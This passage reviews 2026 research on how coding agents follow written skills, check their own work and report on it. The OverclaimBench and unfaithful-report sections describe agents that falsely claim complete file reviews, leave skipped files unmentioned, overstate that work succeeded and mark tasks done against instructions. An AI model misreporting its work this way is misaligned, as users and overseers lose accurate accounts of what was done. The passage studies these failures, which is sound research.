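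The items that count are meant to come from the skill alone, so the researchers hid each skill from a strong model and dropped any requirement that the model met anyway. This test would remove a requirement to write readable code, but it could keep a requirement to set rate limits per user where common practice is to set them per IP address.

The score combines three measures:

- Trigger (g) is 1 if the trajectory shows the agent retrieving the skill, and 0 otherwise.
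- Compliance (C) is the weighted share of the skill's prescribed requirements that the run meets.
- Boundary (B) is the weighted share of the skill's prohibitions that the run respects.

The formula is SU = g × (0.7C + 0.3B).

The invented payments skill has four prescribed steps and one prohibition. Suppose the steps carry equal weight. An agent opens the skill but reads only 37 of the forty files and does not re-run the validation script. It cites a line for each finding, fills every field and changes no source file. Compliance is 2/4 and Boundary is 1, so SU = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65. An agent that did the same work without opening the skill would score 0. One that opened the skill and then stopped would score 0.3, because it would have broken no prohibition. SU is therefore much closer to requirement coverage than to a pass rate.

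### Opening a skill and following it

Han and colleagues tested eight models in Claude Code and Codex. The table below shows some of the results. The Compliance and Boundary columns cover only runs in which the agent opened the skill, while the last column covers all runs.

| Model | Harness | Skill opened | Compliance | Boundary | SU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Code | 97% | 0.625 | 0.723 | 0.613 |
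| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 97% | 0.490 | 0.709 | 0.503 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 94% | 0.638 | 0.710 | 0.597 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Codex | 88% | 0.626 | 0.721 | 0.559 |
| GLM-5.1 | Claude Code | 32% | 0.638 | 0.632 | 0.267 or 0.202 |
| GLM-5.1 | Codex | 71% | 0.599 | 0.616 | 0.421 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | Claude Code | 34% | 0.576 | 0.464 | 0.190 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | Codex | 68% | 0.304 | 0.571 | 0.238 |

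(The paper prints two scores for GLM-5.1 in Claude Code. The lower one fits the model's trigger rate.)

The best score was 0.613, for GPT-5.5 in Claude Code. The two Claude Opus models in the same harness scored within 0.02 of it, a difference too small to mean much. GPT-5.4 judged the items that a program couldn't check, and when it rescored 83 runs three times, the score of a single run varied with a standard deviation of about 0.14. Over 177 tasks, the judge alone therefore adds an uncertainty of about 0.01 to each model's mean.

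Compliance after triggering never exceeded 0.638, so even the most compliant agents missed over a third of the prescribed requirements, by weight, in skills they had opened. GLM-5.1 reached that maximum in Claude Code but opened the skill in only 32% of runs. A model can therefore be poor at finding skills but follow them as well as any other.

An experiment in Codex supports this separation. The researchers put the skill's full text into the agent's initial instructions, so it no longer had to open a file. This raised Trigger, especially for models that seldom opened skills unaided. But SU barely changed on tasks where the agent used the skill under both arrangements. Supplying the text solves the problem of finding the skill but leaves most missed steps in place.

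The results for prohibitions are harder to interpret because an agent gets Boundary credit even in runs where it never read the prohibitions. Over all runs, every model scored higher on Boundary than on Compliance in both harnesses. Four models did not open the skill in more than half of their Claude Code runs. The published averages imply that in those runs they still respected roughly 60% to 64% of the prohibitions and met 37% or 38% of the prescribed requirements. When they opened the skill, they met 58% to 64% of the requirements but did not consistently respect more of the prohibitions. Kimi-K2.6's Boundary score was about 0.64 with the skill closed and 0.464 with it open.

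These back-calculations are rough, because the paper's averages aren't all consistent and the agents may have opened skills on different kinds of task. They suggest that the screening let through a fair number of requirements that agents can meet without the skill. Opening a skill appears to help agents carry out steps much more than it helps them refrain from actions.

Agents may be especially poor at restraint when using audit skills. Boundary scores were higher than Compliance scores in every skill category except security and compliance, where agents carried out the prescribed steps reasonably well but had their lowest Boundary scores. Compliance was highest for skills that name a tool, file format or definite operation, and lower for open-ended work such as business analysis. The payments skill's instruction to "re-run the validation script" is similarly concrete.

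The harness also affected the scores. GPT-5.5 opened the skill equally often in Claude Code and Codex, but its compliance afterwards was 0.625 in Claude Code and 0.490 in Codex. Han and colleagues take such differences as evidence that skill use is a property of the combination of model and harness. Part of the gap may simply come from the turn limit, which was 120 in Claude Code but only 80 in Codex, since an agent that runs out of turns misses the skill's last steps.

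Skill-Use does not vary the length of the trajectory or the amount of text around the task. It can record that an agent never re-ran the validation script, but not whether the agent would have done so in a shorter task. Its results are evidence that agents skip steps in skills they have read, but not evidence for or against the idea that agents follow rules less reliably as tasks get longer or the surrounding text grows.

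Most rubric items also concern single requirements, but many procedures depend on relations between requirements. A skill might require the agent to open every file before starting the report, or let a customer's own severity scale override the default. SLBench (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests such relations. Han and colleagues describe it as having 86 tasks that cover preconditions, constraints and overrides within a skill. It loads the whole skill at the start, so the agent can't fail because it never opened the skill.

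### Runs that follow a skill only partly

Han and colleagues also compared skill use with task success. They took 779 Claude Code runs in which the agent had opened the skill, and paired each with a run by the same model on the same task with the skill library disabled. On average, runs with an SU above about 0.5 completed more of the task than their counterparts, and runs below that completed less.

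An agent that opens the skill and breaks no prohibition needs a Compliance score of only 0.29 to reach the threshold. In the payments audit, carrying out one of the four steps would give 0.475, and carrying out two would give 0.65.

When an agent half-follows a procedure, the researchers argue, it commits to a tool or format that it doesn't carry through, so the result is neither what the skill prescribes nor what the model would have produced by itself. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because nobody assigned agents to follow half a skill. SU is itself a result of the run, so a run that goes wrong for an unrelated reason, such as a failed installation that uses up its turns, will tend to score badly on both SU and task completion. Pairing by task and model accounts for difficult tasks but not for these unrelated failures. A stronger test would give agents versions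 of a skill cut short at different points and compare how much of the task they complete.

### Four ways of sorting what went wrong

A score such as SU measures how much of a procedure an agent carried out. The four classification studies examine why agents fail, and they start from different material.

*How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection* tested 37 skills with four models in Linux-kernel audits covering 100 known vulnerabilities. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, compared agents given a skill, agents given cleaned-up records of earlier attempts, and agents given neither. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills*, compared one run with a skill to one without it on each of 49 software tasks. Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, looked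 for cases in which a skill made the agent fail or cost much more.

| Study | What receives a label | Who labels | Check on the labels | Leading categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection* | The main cause of each unsuccessful run | A model | On 374 runs, two people agreed in 77.8%, and the final human label matched the model's in 80.5% | Relevant evidence not analysed, 29.3%; coverage gap in the skill, 15.8%; no kernel-specific reasoning procedure in the skill, 15.6% |
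| Jiang and colleagues | The dominant pattern in each run, including successes | A model | One person and the model sorted 238 preliminary labels into the same categories in 95.8% of cases | Of 528 runs with a skill: success guided by the skill, about 325; checking without running the code, 62; guidance misapplied or ignored, 53 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Each difference between a run with the skill and one without | Fixed rules | No comparison with human labels | Of 522 labels: extra handling of edge cases, about 186; text copied from the skill, 184; unrequested content, 99 |
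| Dong and colleagues | The root cause of harm from a skill | The researchers | Group consensus on each case | Of 125 failures: faulty or missing part of the task, 86; output in the wrong place, 24; environment mismatch, 13 |

In the Linux-kernel study, a run succeeded only if the agent named the right function, statement and class of weakness. Of the 14,800 runs, 11.1% succeeded. For each of the roughly 13,000 failures, a model received the correct answer, the trajectory and the skill, and chose one main cause from a list. It attributed about 60% of the failures to the agent's execution and 40% to limitations of the skill.

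In one failure attributed to the skill, the agent replaced the skill's checklist with a generic review and never did the timer analysis that would have exposed the bug. The study classifies this as a dependency gap, its category for skills that rely on missing files, tools or earlier results and offer no workable alternative.

Most of these runs, though, are poor evidence about lost requirements. An auditor can follow every instruction and still miss that one function uses memory another has already freed. "Relevant evidence not analysed" covers both agents that skipped a file the skill told them to read and agents that chose badly where the skill left the choice to them.

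How failures divide between agent and skill also depends on which skills a study includes. When the kernel researchers tested the five best skills on 100 new vulnerabilities, skill limitations accounted for only 8.67% of failures. Neither that figure nor the 40% describes agents in general.

Dong and colleagues count a failed run as one the skill contributed to only if another run on the same task passed, either without a skill or with a different one. In 46 of the 125 failures that met this test, the agent implemented a required element wrongly, and in 36 it left one out. In one of the omissions, the agent had to build a question-answering demo with four configurable settings. The skill's example showed three of them, and the agent added options for those three but not the fourth, although the user's request listed it. The skill was relevant to the task and its example was correct, but the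 agent treated the example as the full specification.

The same study found 182 cases in which a run passed but used more tokens and took longer than its counterpart, with at least one of the two more than doubling. The most common reason was excessive or repeated verification, with 67 cases. These cases were selected, so they don't show how often checking is wasteful, but they do show that an instruction to verify can add many tokens and much time even when nothing is wrong.

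A weakness of this method is that it compares single runs. If an agent has a 50% chance of passing a task with or without a skill, the run with the skill will fail and the run without it will pass in a quarter of pairs. Chance affects the comparisons between skills even more. With six skill versions and the same 50% chance, at least one will pass and at least one will fail 97% of the time. Dong and colleagues read the trajectories and discarded cases with weak evidence, cutting 315 candidate failures to 125, which should have removed many that were due to chance. It can't remove them all, because readers can often find a convincing explanation for a failure that would not have happened again.

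### Misapplied guidance and stopping too early

Jiang and colleagues developed their categories, which they call modes of skill use, from the trajectories. A model wrote free-form descriptions of 240 runs, then merged the 238 usable ones into twelve modes. Three modes are kinds of success. The others include wrong file formats, corrupted shell commands, flawed algorithms and running out of time.

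The researchers then had a model label 528 matched sets of three runs. Of the 202 failures with a skill, it labeled 62 as cases where the agent checked its work by reading it without running it, which resembles the failed checking in the code-audit experiment. It labeled another 53 as guidance misapplied or ignored, the failure mode closest to a lost requirement. But this mode includes both agents that disregarded a skill and agents that applied it mechanically where it didn't fit. A firmer instruction might help with the first problem but would probably aggravate the second.

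Comparing the arms suggests which failures a written procedure prevents. Environment or tooling failures made up 5.3% of runs with no earlier experience supplied and 0.2% of runs with a skill. Checking without running the code barely changed, from 12.5% to 11.7%. Agents seem to carry out the setup commands a skill lists, but advice to verify has had much less effect on how they verify.

In Zhou and colleagues' experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the skills raised the average test pass rate by only 0.3 percentage points, and 45 of the 49 tasks showed no change. But the trajectories differed in 696 places. Fixed rules assigned those differences to five patterns, such as adding extra handling for edge cases or copying text verbatim from a skill into code where it doesn't belong.

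The skill hurt performance on only one task, a prompt-engineering task that received none of these labels. The agent passed every test without the skill and 80% with it. Zhou and colleagues think the agent stopped because the skill ended with a step to commit and document the work. Without the skill, it had gone on to validate its output. They call it premature closure when the agent treats the skill's last step as the end of the job and skips a check it would otherwise have made.

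The case comes from one task with a single run in each condition, so the researchers declined to add a sixth pattern. Skill authors can still take the easy precaution of making the final check the last step. In the payments skill, re-running validation already comes last. If a later author added "save the report and notify the user" below it, an agent could treat saving as the end and never recheck a report it had edited in the meantime.

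Zhou and colleagues go further and recommend that skills describe the properties of correct output instead of how to produce it. That would work for the line numbers and report fields, but not for "open every file in scope", because the report doesn't show which files the agent opened.

### One failed audit under six schemes

In another invented run of the payments audit, the skill requires a line number for every finding, but the sample report in the same SKILL.md shows a finding with only a file name. The agent opens the skill, reads all forty files and changes none of them. Its first draft has eleven findings, two of which follow the sample and name only a file. After its last edit, the agent runs the validation script. The script checks for empty fields but not for line numbers, so the report passes, and the agent saves it and stops. In a second run without the skill, the agent rereads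 its draft and adds the missing line numbers.

| Scheme | Question | Answer for this run |
|---|---|---|
| The four classes of the code-audit experiment | Where did the defect first become visible? | In the first draft, so it is a lost requirement |
| Han and colleagues | At which stage of using the skill did the agent fall short? | In carrying out the steps: three of four met, no prohibition broken, SU of 0.825 |
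| *How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection* | Was the agent or the skill mainly at fault? | The skill, if the labeller blames the sample; the agent, if the labeller thinks the written rule was clear enough |
| Jiang and colleagues | Which pattern dominated the run? | Output in the wrong format, or guidance misapplied or ignored |
| Zhou and colleagues | What did the agent do differently with the skill? | Copied from the sample, if the wording is close enough for the rules to detect; no label for stopping early |
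| Dong and colleagues | How did the skill make the result worse than in the other run? | It led the agent to omit a required element |

All six answers can be right at once. Someone deciding where to put a check would want the first, because it shows that a program could have caught the defect as soon as the draft was written. The skill's author would learn more from the last, which leads back to the sample report. An SU of 0.825 would compare very well with the benchmark's best average, but the customer still has a report with two findings that are hard to trace.

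The answers also depend on facts outside the run. If the agent had omitted the line numbers in the second run too, Dong and colleagues' method would not count the failure, even though the defective report would be the same. Two careful readers could also understand the trajectory correctly but disagree about whether the agent or the skill was at fault, because they disagree about how clear an instruction has to be before the agent is responsible for following it.

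For this reason, counts from different schemes can't be added together or compared. Jiang and colleagues' 53 runs with misapplied or ignored guidance and Dong and colleagues' 36 omitted elements both include some behaviour that the audit researchers would call a lost requirement and some that they would classify differently. Neither number measures how often agents lose requirements.

### What a model's label can establish about cause

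Labels are most dependable when they record an event, such as the agent opening SKILL.md. Han and colleagues' judge answers one yes-or-no question at a time. It has to rely on tool calls and finished files instead of the agent's own account, because judges had given credit during development to models that described a behaviour but never put it in the output.

People disagree even on narrow questions. When people marked 100 rubric items in the benchmark, they agreed on 86. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.65. In the Linux-kernel study, where the labeller had to pick one cause from a long list, the model's labels matched the settled human ones about as often as two people matched each other. That is respectable, but roughly one label in five was still wrong by the study's own standard. Errors at that rate would not eliminate a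 category with 29% of the failures, but they could account for all of a category with 0.9%.

Jiang and colleagues report a much higher kappa of 0.952, but for an easier task. A person and a model each sorted 238 short descriptions into the twelve modes, using the same definitions. The person also compared the descriptions with 714 trajectories and confirmed every one. Neither check covers the 1,584 labels behind the study's percentages, which a model assigned afterwards. For those, the model saw only the first 4,000 and last 8,000 characters of each trajectory. An incorrect plan written at turn 12 of a long run could easily fall in the omitted text, and its consequences would then look like the origin of the failure.

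Strangely, the model also classed 10.4% of the runs that were given no earlier experience (about 55) as successes guided by a skill. Either those agents had some other skill available or the model credited a skill they didn't have.

Saying what caused a failure is a stronger claim than labeling it, because it implies that the run would have gone differently without that cause. The Linux-kernel researchers came close to testing this when they rewrote the five best skills in response to failures and ran them on new vulnerabilities, with 2,000 runs before the rewrite and 2,000 after.

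| Failures attributed to | Original skills | Rewritten skills |
|---|---|---|
| Limitations of the skill | about 163 | 1 |
| The agent's execution | about 1,716 | 1,775 |
| Total | 1,879 | 1,776 |

Failures attributed to the skill almost disappeared, but the total fell by only 103, and failures attributed to the agent rose by about 59. If a limitation of the skill had been the sole cause of each of the 163 failures first attributed to it, removing that limitation should have prevented more of them. Many probably had a second fault that became the main one once the first was gone. The model may also be less likely to attribute failures to a skill that gives more detailed instructions, whether or not the agent's task has become easier. Classifying each failure by a single main cause hides both possibilities.

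Dong and colleagues tested whether a model could reproduce their labels, and it matched 111 of the 125 functional failures and 132 of the 182 cost increases. The model received only pairs that the researchers had already confirmed as harm from a skill, so the result shows it can sort such cases by type. The test did not measure whether the model can tell harm caused by a skill from an ordinary failed run, which an agent platform would need to do when screening new skills.

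In the payments audit, a model that reads the failed trajectory can suggest that the sample report caused the missing line numbers. Confirming this would take repeated runs with the sample corrected, as with the incorrect plan in the earlier example, but the suggestion removes the need to test every sentence in the skill.

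## Records of agents checking and reporting their own work

A trajectory includes the agent's own checks and its closing message to the user, so researchers can compare what an agent did with what it reported doing. This helps show whether an agent notices when it has dropped a requirement. Four studies from 2026 make this comparison, two in controlled tasks and two in developers' real sessions. Agents in the controlled tasks nearly always ran some kind of check, but the check often missed the error, and agents that left work unfinished seldom told the user.

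### Three ways a self-check can fail

Suppose the agent in the payments audit has opened 37 of the 40 files and is about to hand over its report. It might run no check. It might run the validation script, which tests for empty fields and can't detect unread files, and treat the pass as proof that the audit is complete. Or it might list the files it has opened, get 37 names, and still tell the user that it reviewed all 40.

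The user gets much the same message each time, but the remedies differ. A hook that blocks delivery until a check has run would help an agent that runs no checks, but not the agent that relied on the validation script. That agent needs a check that tests the right property. The agent that listed 37 files already has the correct answer in its context, so somebody has to compare its message with the record.

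### How much a passed self-check is worth

In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran ten models three times each on the 89 command-line tasks of TerminalBench 2.1. The agents had no skill to follow, so their errors could be of any kind, and the harness's basic instructions didn't tell them to verify their work.

Three language models read each trajectory and marked the earliest point at which the agent had a complete solution, which the study calls a candidate. The researchers then replayed the recorded commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the official test to see whether the candidate was correct before the agent started checking it.

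A check counted if the agent obtained outside evidence about at least one requirement of the task, for example by running a test or looking at the output file. A statement that the work looked correct did not count. In one task, GLM-5.2 had to complete a computer-checked proof that addition is commutative. It wrote a full proof, but the compiler rejected a line. The agent fixed the line and recompiled the proof successfully. The first compilation counts as a check that exposed an error, and the final result counts as a successful repair.

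| Measure | Average over ten models |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the agent checked | 99.5% |
| Wrong candidates in which the check exposed an error | 61.4% |
| Correct candidates that passed the check | 90.3% |
| Candidates that passed the check and were correct | 51.5% of those that passed |
| Exposed errors that the agent went on to repair | 49.4% |

Agents almost never skipped checking, so the common failure was a check that didn't test for the actual error. The labelling rules support this reading, because an error counted as exposed whenever the output visibly contradicted a requirement, even if the agent overlooked it. In nearly all of the other 39% of wrong candidates, the check therefore produced no visible sign of the error.

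The 51.5% figure covers only the first complete candidate and the first round of checks, before any repair, so it doesn't mean that half of all finished tasks with a passed self-check are wrong. Agents often kept working after that point, and their average accuracy rose from 32% at the first candidate to 57% at the end.

How likely passing work is to be correct also depends on how often the agent gets the work right before the check. Suppose 32% of an agent's candidates are correct. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 289 of the 320 correct ones pass, and so do about 262 of the 680 wrong ones. A candidate that passes then has a 52% chance of being correct, close to the measured average. If 800 of the 1,000 were correct, the same check would pass about 722 correct candidates and 77 wrong ones, and a candidate that passed would have a 90% chance of being correct. A passed self-check would therefore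 look much more reliable for an audit skill that agents usually follow correctly, even if the check still missed 39% of defective reports.

Stronger models did not detect a larger share of their errors. GPT-5.5's checks exposed 50% of its wrong candidates, compared with 70% for the small model Qwen3.5-9B, probably because GPT-5.5 makes fewer obvious mistakes and the ones it does make are harder to find. Candidates that passed GPT-5.5's checks were still more often correct (64%) than those that passed Qwen3.5-9B's (30%), because GPT-5.5's first candidates were right four times as often.

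All these figures depend partly on the labels. On 20 trajectories whose labels people had reviewed and corrected, the three models got 77% to 87% right. The study combined their answers by majority vote, which should improve accuracy, but differences of a few percentage points between models mean little.

### Training a model to check its own candidates

Luo and colleagues also tried to improve self-checking through training. A common method is to train a weaker model to imitate a stronger model's work on whole tasks. The weaker model is then trained on checks and repairs of the stronger model's candidate solutions, which may contain different mistakes from those the weaker model makes.

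In the proposed method, the weaker model works until it has a complete candidate, and then the stronger model, GLM-5.2, takes over. The researchers gave GLM-5.2 a long instruction to identify the success conditions in the original task, test the candidate against them, repair any defects and test again. They also told it to disregard evidence from before the last relevant change, which guards against editing drift. They kept only the runs that ended in a correct solution, deleted the instruction, and trained the weaker model on GLM-5.2's part of each run.

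| Model | Before training | Trained on whole runs by GLM-5.2 | Trained on GLM-5.2's checks of the model's own candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |

The figures are the share of TerminalBench tasks solved, averaged over three runs. On SWE-bench Verified, a different set of coding tasks, imitating whole runs lowered scores by 6 to 26 percentage points. The new method changed scores by −2 to +4 points.

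After training, the share of tasks the models solved rose by an average of 12.7 percentage points. Better first candidates, produced before any checking began, accounted for 5.5 points, and later improvement accounted for the other 7.2. The breakdown doesn't show how much of that later improvement came from detecting more errors and how much from repairing more of the errors detected. The experiment also didn't test whether the trained models followed a written procedure.

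### Reviews that leave files unopened

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents' final reports match their actions. In its benchmark, OverclaimBench, an agent reviews 100 to 519 files and writes a one-page brief. The prompt also asks the agent to state how it scoped its review. The five scenarios are a security audit, an infrastructure review, a decision on releasing a payments service, a review of mathematical proofs and a sprint plan for a software team.

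The researchers searched each tool output in the trajectory for lines that occur in only one file. They counted a file as touched if even one such line reached the agent or one of its subagents (other model sessions to which it delegates work). This test is lenient, since a keyword search that happens to return one such line is enough.

For runs that left files untouched, Claude Opus 4.8 compared the agent's final message and saved report with the list of those files. It then labeled whether the agent disclosed the gap, didn't mention it, or falsely claimed to have read everything. The study calls the last two misleading.

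Twelve models each did 20 runs per scenario, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three scenarios involving code. The Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini models ran in their makers' harnesses, and the four open models ran in Claude Code.

| Model | Touched every file | Falsely claimed completeness | Did not mention the gap | Disclosed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
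| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 74% | 9% | 18% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
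| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| All runs | 32% | 53% | 28% | 20% |

The last three columns show percentages of the incomplete runs only. Agents skipped files in about 68% of the 1,140 runs. In about 80% of those incomplete runs, they either claimed the work was complete or did not mention the skipped files, so about 55% of all runs produced misleading reports.

Length is a poor explanation for the skipped files. Every scenario fit in the context windows of all eight proprietary models, and the security audit was only 17,381 tokens long. In one run, GPT-5.6-luna read every line of the audit without subagents and reported all four planted defects.

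However, an unopened file isn't always a lost requirement. The tasks asked for a brief on a whole collection, and Smyth and colleagues accept that an agent can legitimately search selectively. In one release review, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read about 100 files in full and searched the other 120 or so for specific faults. It never touched 54 files, but a reader would know roughly where the gaps were. In another run of the same review, it touched 175 of the 221 files and wrote that it had read all of them, "not a sample". If an audit skill had required the agent to open every file, both runs would have missed that requirement, but a reader could have learned this only from the first report.

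The researchers designed the scenarios to make thorough review difficult and developed them mostly by testing them on Claude Opus. Simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the 68% is not an estimate for everyday work. When the judge classified each incomplete run eight times, it gave the same answer every time in 91% of cases. This shows that the judge was mostly consistent, but people might still distinguish silence from a false claim differently.

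In a further 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models, requiring subagents raised the share of runs that touched every file from 43% to 67.5%. Among incomplete reviews, the share with misleading reports also rose, from 81% to 94%, which supports the paper's conclusion that delegation doesn't make agents more honest. Users were still better off, because more reviews were complete and misleading reports therefore fell from 46% of all runs to 30.5%.

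### An audit with 25 unopened files

In one run of the security audit, GPT-5.6-terra reviewed the code of a billing service but never opened 25 of the 100 files, most of them in the service's business logic layer. Its report described a review of the whole application, including every registered web route, authentication, data handling and several other areas. The model didn't claim to have read every file, but it also didn't mention the 25 it had not opened, so the judge classified the run as leaving the gap out of the report.

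The service had four planted defects. The agent reported that the service stored and returned full card numbers and kept partner bank details unencrypted. The agent missed the other two defects, an account-statement download link that never expired and password-reset links that remained in a log.

The agent missed two defects even though it had read all four defective files in full. It had left other files unopened, and a check that counted opened files would have caught that gap but would not have led to either missed defect. Unread files did matter in other runs. Across the benchmark, agents reported a planted defect 83% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to recognize it, and 2% of the time when they had not.

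Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that touched every file. Agents that disclosed a gap in their review missed 77%, presumably because disclosure was most common in the proof scenario, where defects were hardest to find, and not because disclosure made the reviews worse. The 58% and 32% figures also combine different scenarios, so the skipped files may not explain the whole difference between them.

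### Real checks that established something else

In ordinary development, a false report often comes with a check that the agent really ran. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected cases in which a developer disputed an agent's claim about completed work and the agent then admitted the claim was false or corrected it. They classified 339 such claims by comparing each with the session's records.

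Agents overstated their success in 69% of the claims. In the largest group of these, about a third of all claims, the agent called work complete when a required part was missing. In another 17%, the agent treated an intermediate step or a limited check as proof that the finished product worked. Only 6% misdescribed the outcome of a check.

| What the agent did | What that established | What the agent reported | What turned out later |
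|---|---|---|---|
| Started a plugin by itself with a mock client | The plugin could start in isolation | It should start normally | It hung when the user tried it |
| Pushed a fix and looked at the live service's status | An older version was healthy | The fix was deployed and healthy | The old process was still running |
| Changed one form and built the project | The code compiled | All changes were in place | Other controls on the page still had the old inputs |
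| Ran a code checker and kept only its summary line | The checker had run on 236 files | Everything was clean | A later check found a formatting error |

The first three agents checked a narrower property, or the wrong version, and reported the broader result. The fourth removed the part of the output that could have contained the verdict, so its context no longer held the evidence it needed. None of these cases would look like a skipped check in a trajectory, because each includes a command that ran and returned a favourable result.

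The payments agent made the same kind of claim when it reported a pass after an unchecked edit. It could instead have said which version the script checked, and which properties the script tested and which it did not. Yang and colleagues recommend such reports but haven't tested whether they help readers.

Their list of error types may also help another model find false claims. The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra 409 reports and the preceding session records. Asked simply to find unfaithful claims, the model found 60% of those the researchers had identified, and 79% of its matched accusations were correct. Those figures rose to 87% and 91% when it followed a procedure based on the list, extracting each claim and comparing it with the records. The procedure differed from the simple request in several ways, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of the list alone. The researchers also designed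 the detector, so their annotations may share its blind spots.

### What developers complain about

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection of real sessions, with 20,574 from 1,639 public code repositories, dating from September 2024 to April 2026. GPT-5.4 read each session and extracted episodes in which the developer corrected or objected to something the agent had done. A second pass cut the 29,896 candidate episodes to 16,118 by removing those that the conversation didn't support. Two people reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

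Violated instructions were the most common problem, at 38% of episodes. Agents inaccurately reported their own work in 23%. An episode could have more than one label. These percentages are shares of complaints, so they don't mean that agents misreported their work in 23% of sessions.

Some of the violated instructions closely resemble lost steps in a skill. For example, developers told agents to mark a task done only after explicit approval, but agents marked it done without approval, even after repeated objections. The labeller attributed 36% of all episodes to the agent not following an instruction it had clearly received, and only 4% to the agent failing to carry earlier context forward. These percentages are rough, because a reader of the log often can't tell whether an instruction was still in the model's context, and the labeller's causes matched the human ones only 72% of the time.

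In one session, a developer asked the agent to re-verify a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that it had done a full review, including executable checks, and that all ten items were complete. The developer then tried to add an IP address and got an error, because the database had no column for it.

Tang and colleagues could see how an episode ended in only 1,504 cases. In 3% of these, the agent corrected itself unprompted, in 91% it did so after the developer objected, and in the rest the developer took over. Episodes entered the collection only because a developer objected, so mistakes that the agent caught and fixed without any objection are usually absent, and the 3% doesn't measure how often agents notice their own mistakes.

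This selection also misses errors that users don't notice or that they fix without complaining. If the payments agent omits a line number, the session contains no complaint when the user never looks for it or fixes the report by hand. Users are therefore more likely to complain about a visible failure, such as a broken feature, than about a skipped re-run of a validation script. The cases behind Yang and colleagues' classification were selected even more narrowly, because they came from these complaints and the agent also had to admit the error.

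To estimate frequency, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample that didn't depend on complaints. Of 435 work reports, 37% contained at least one claim that contradicted the session's records or went beyond them. Judging from the detector's published scores, about one in five of the individual claims it was tested on was unfaithful. The sample covers only developers who agreed to publish their sessions, and it may miss abandoned work. An unsupported claim can still be true, so the 37% is not a rate of failed tasks.

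### Why a check may repeat the omission

When an agent is asked to review its own work, the same model does the review with the same context. If the agent has stopped applying the line-number rule, a request to "review the report" won't remind it of the rule. Neither will the draft, because a missing line number leaves nothing on the page. The agent can then correctly find that the report meets the requirements it is still applying. The earlier audit in which the agent checked its draft against its own incomplete plan would fail this way.

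This argument is an inference that none of the four studies tested. If it is right, it greatly affects how much protection a self-check gives. Suppose an agent loses the line-number rule in 10% of audits, and its final check overlooks missing line numbers 10% of the time. The defect remains in 1% of reports if the two lapses are unrelated, but in 10% if they always occur together, in which case the check adds no protection against it.

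The argument is strongest when compaction has deleted the rule. If the rule is still in context but its influence has weakened, asking the agent to review its work might prompt it to apply the rule again.

Some evidence supports the argument. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof and asked for the usual sign-off, the runs that approved it restated the faulty step in its correct form and asserted that every step had a justification, although the faulty one had none. The model seems to have described the proof it expected, both when reading it and when reporting on it. The researchers offer this as an interpretation, and it concerns a familiar proof rather than a forgotten instruction. In the code-audit experiment, only five of ten runs passed with a generic self-check. That result is also compatible with shared omissions, but the experiment didn't isolate them.

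In the sessions collected by Tang and colleagues, the agent had also violated an instruction in 28% of the episodes with an inaccurate self-report, typically by reporting that it had met a condition when it hadn't. Violated instructions were more common across all episodes, at 38%. The annotation rules favoured as few labels as possible, which may have hidden some of the overlap. These figures show that the two failures can occur together, but they provide no evidence that one makes the other more likely.

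Luo and colleagues' results limit the argument. Their agents checked their own candidates in the same context and still exposed 61% of the wrong ones, so an agent can find many of its errors in the context where it made them. Many of those checks ran a program, and a compiler rejects a faulty proof even if the agent has forgotten a requirement. The 39% that the checks missed may include omissions that the agent repeated when checking, but also faults that would have been hard for anyone to test. OverclaimBench fits the argument least well. An agent that claims to have read 221 files after opening 175 has a record of its tool calls in context, so it could have corrected the claim without remembering any extra rule.

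An experiment could measure the effect by planting omissions. A researcher would save audits once the draft is finished. Some would already be missing a line number that the agent left out. In others, where the agent included every line number, the researcher would delete one from a comparable finding. Each agent would then get the same request to check its report. If agents find the planted omissions much more often than their own, whatever caused the original omission is probably affecting the check too. If they find both equally often, the problem is how they check, and a reviewer without the history would do no better unless it also had a better list of what to look for.

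## Tests of external checklists and independent checks

Checks on an agent's work can vary independently in how specific they are and who applies them. A check can be as general as "review your report" or as specific as a list with an item for each requirement. The checker can be the agent that did the work, a fresh-context reviewer (a model session that took no part in the work) or a program. The code-audit experiment had ten passes with a detailed external checklist and five with a generic self-check, but it changed more than one thing at once, so it's unclear which change helped.

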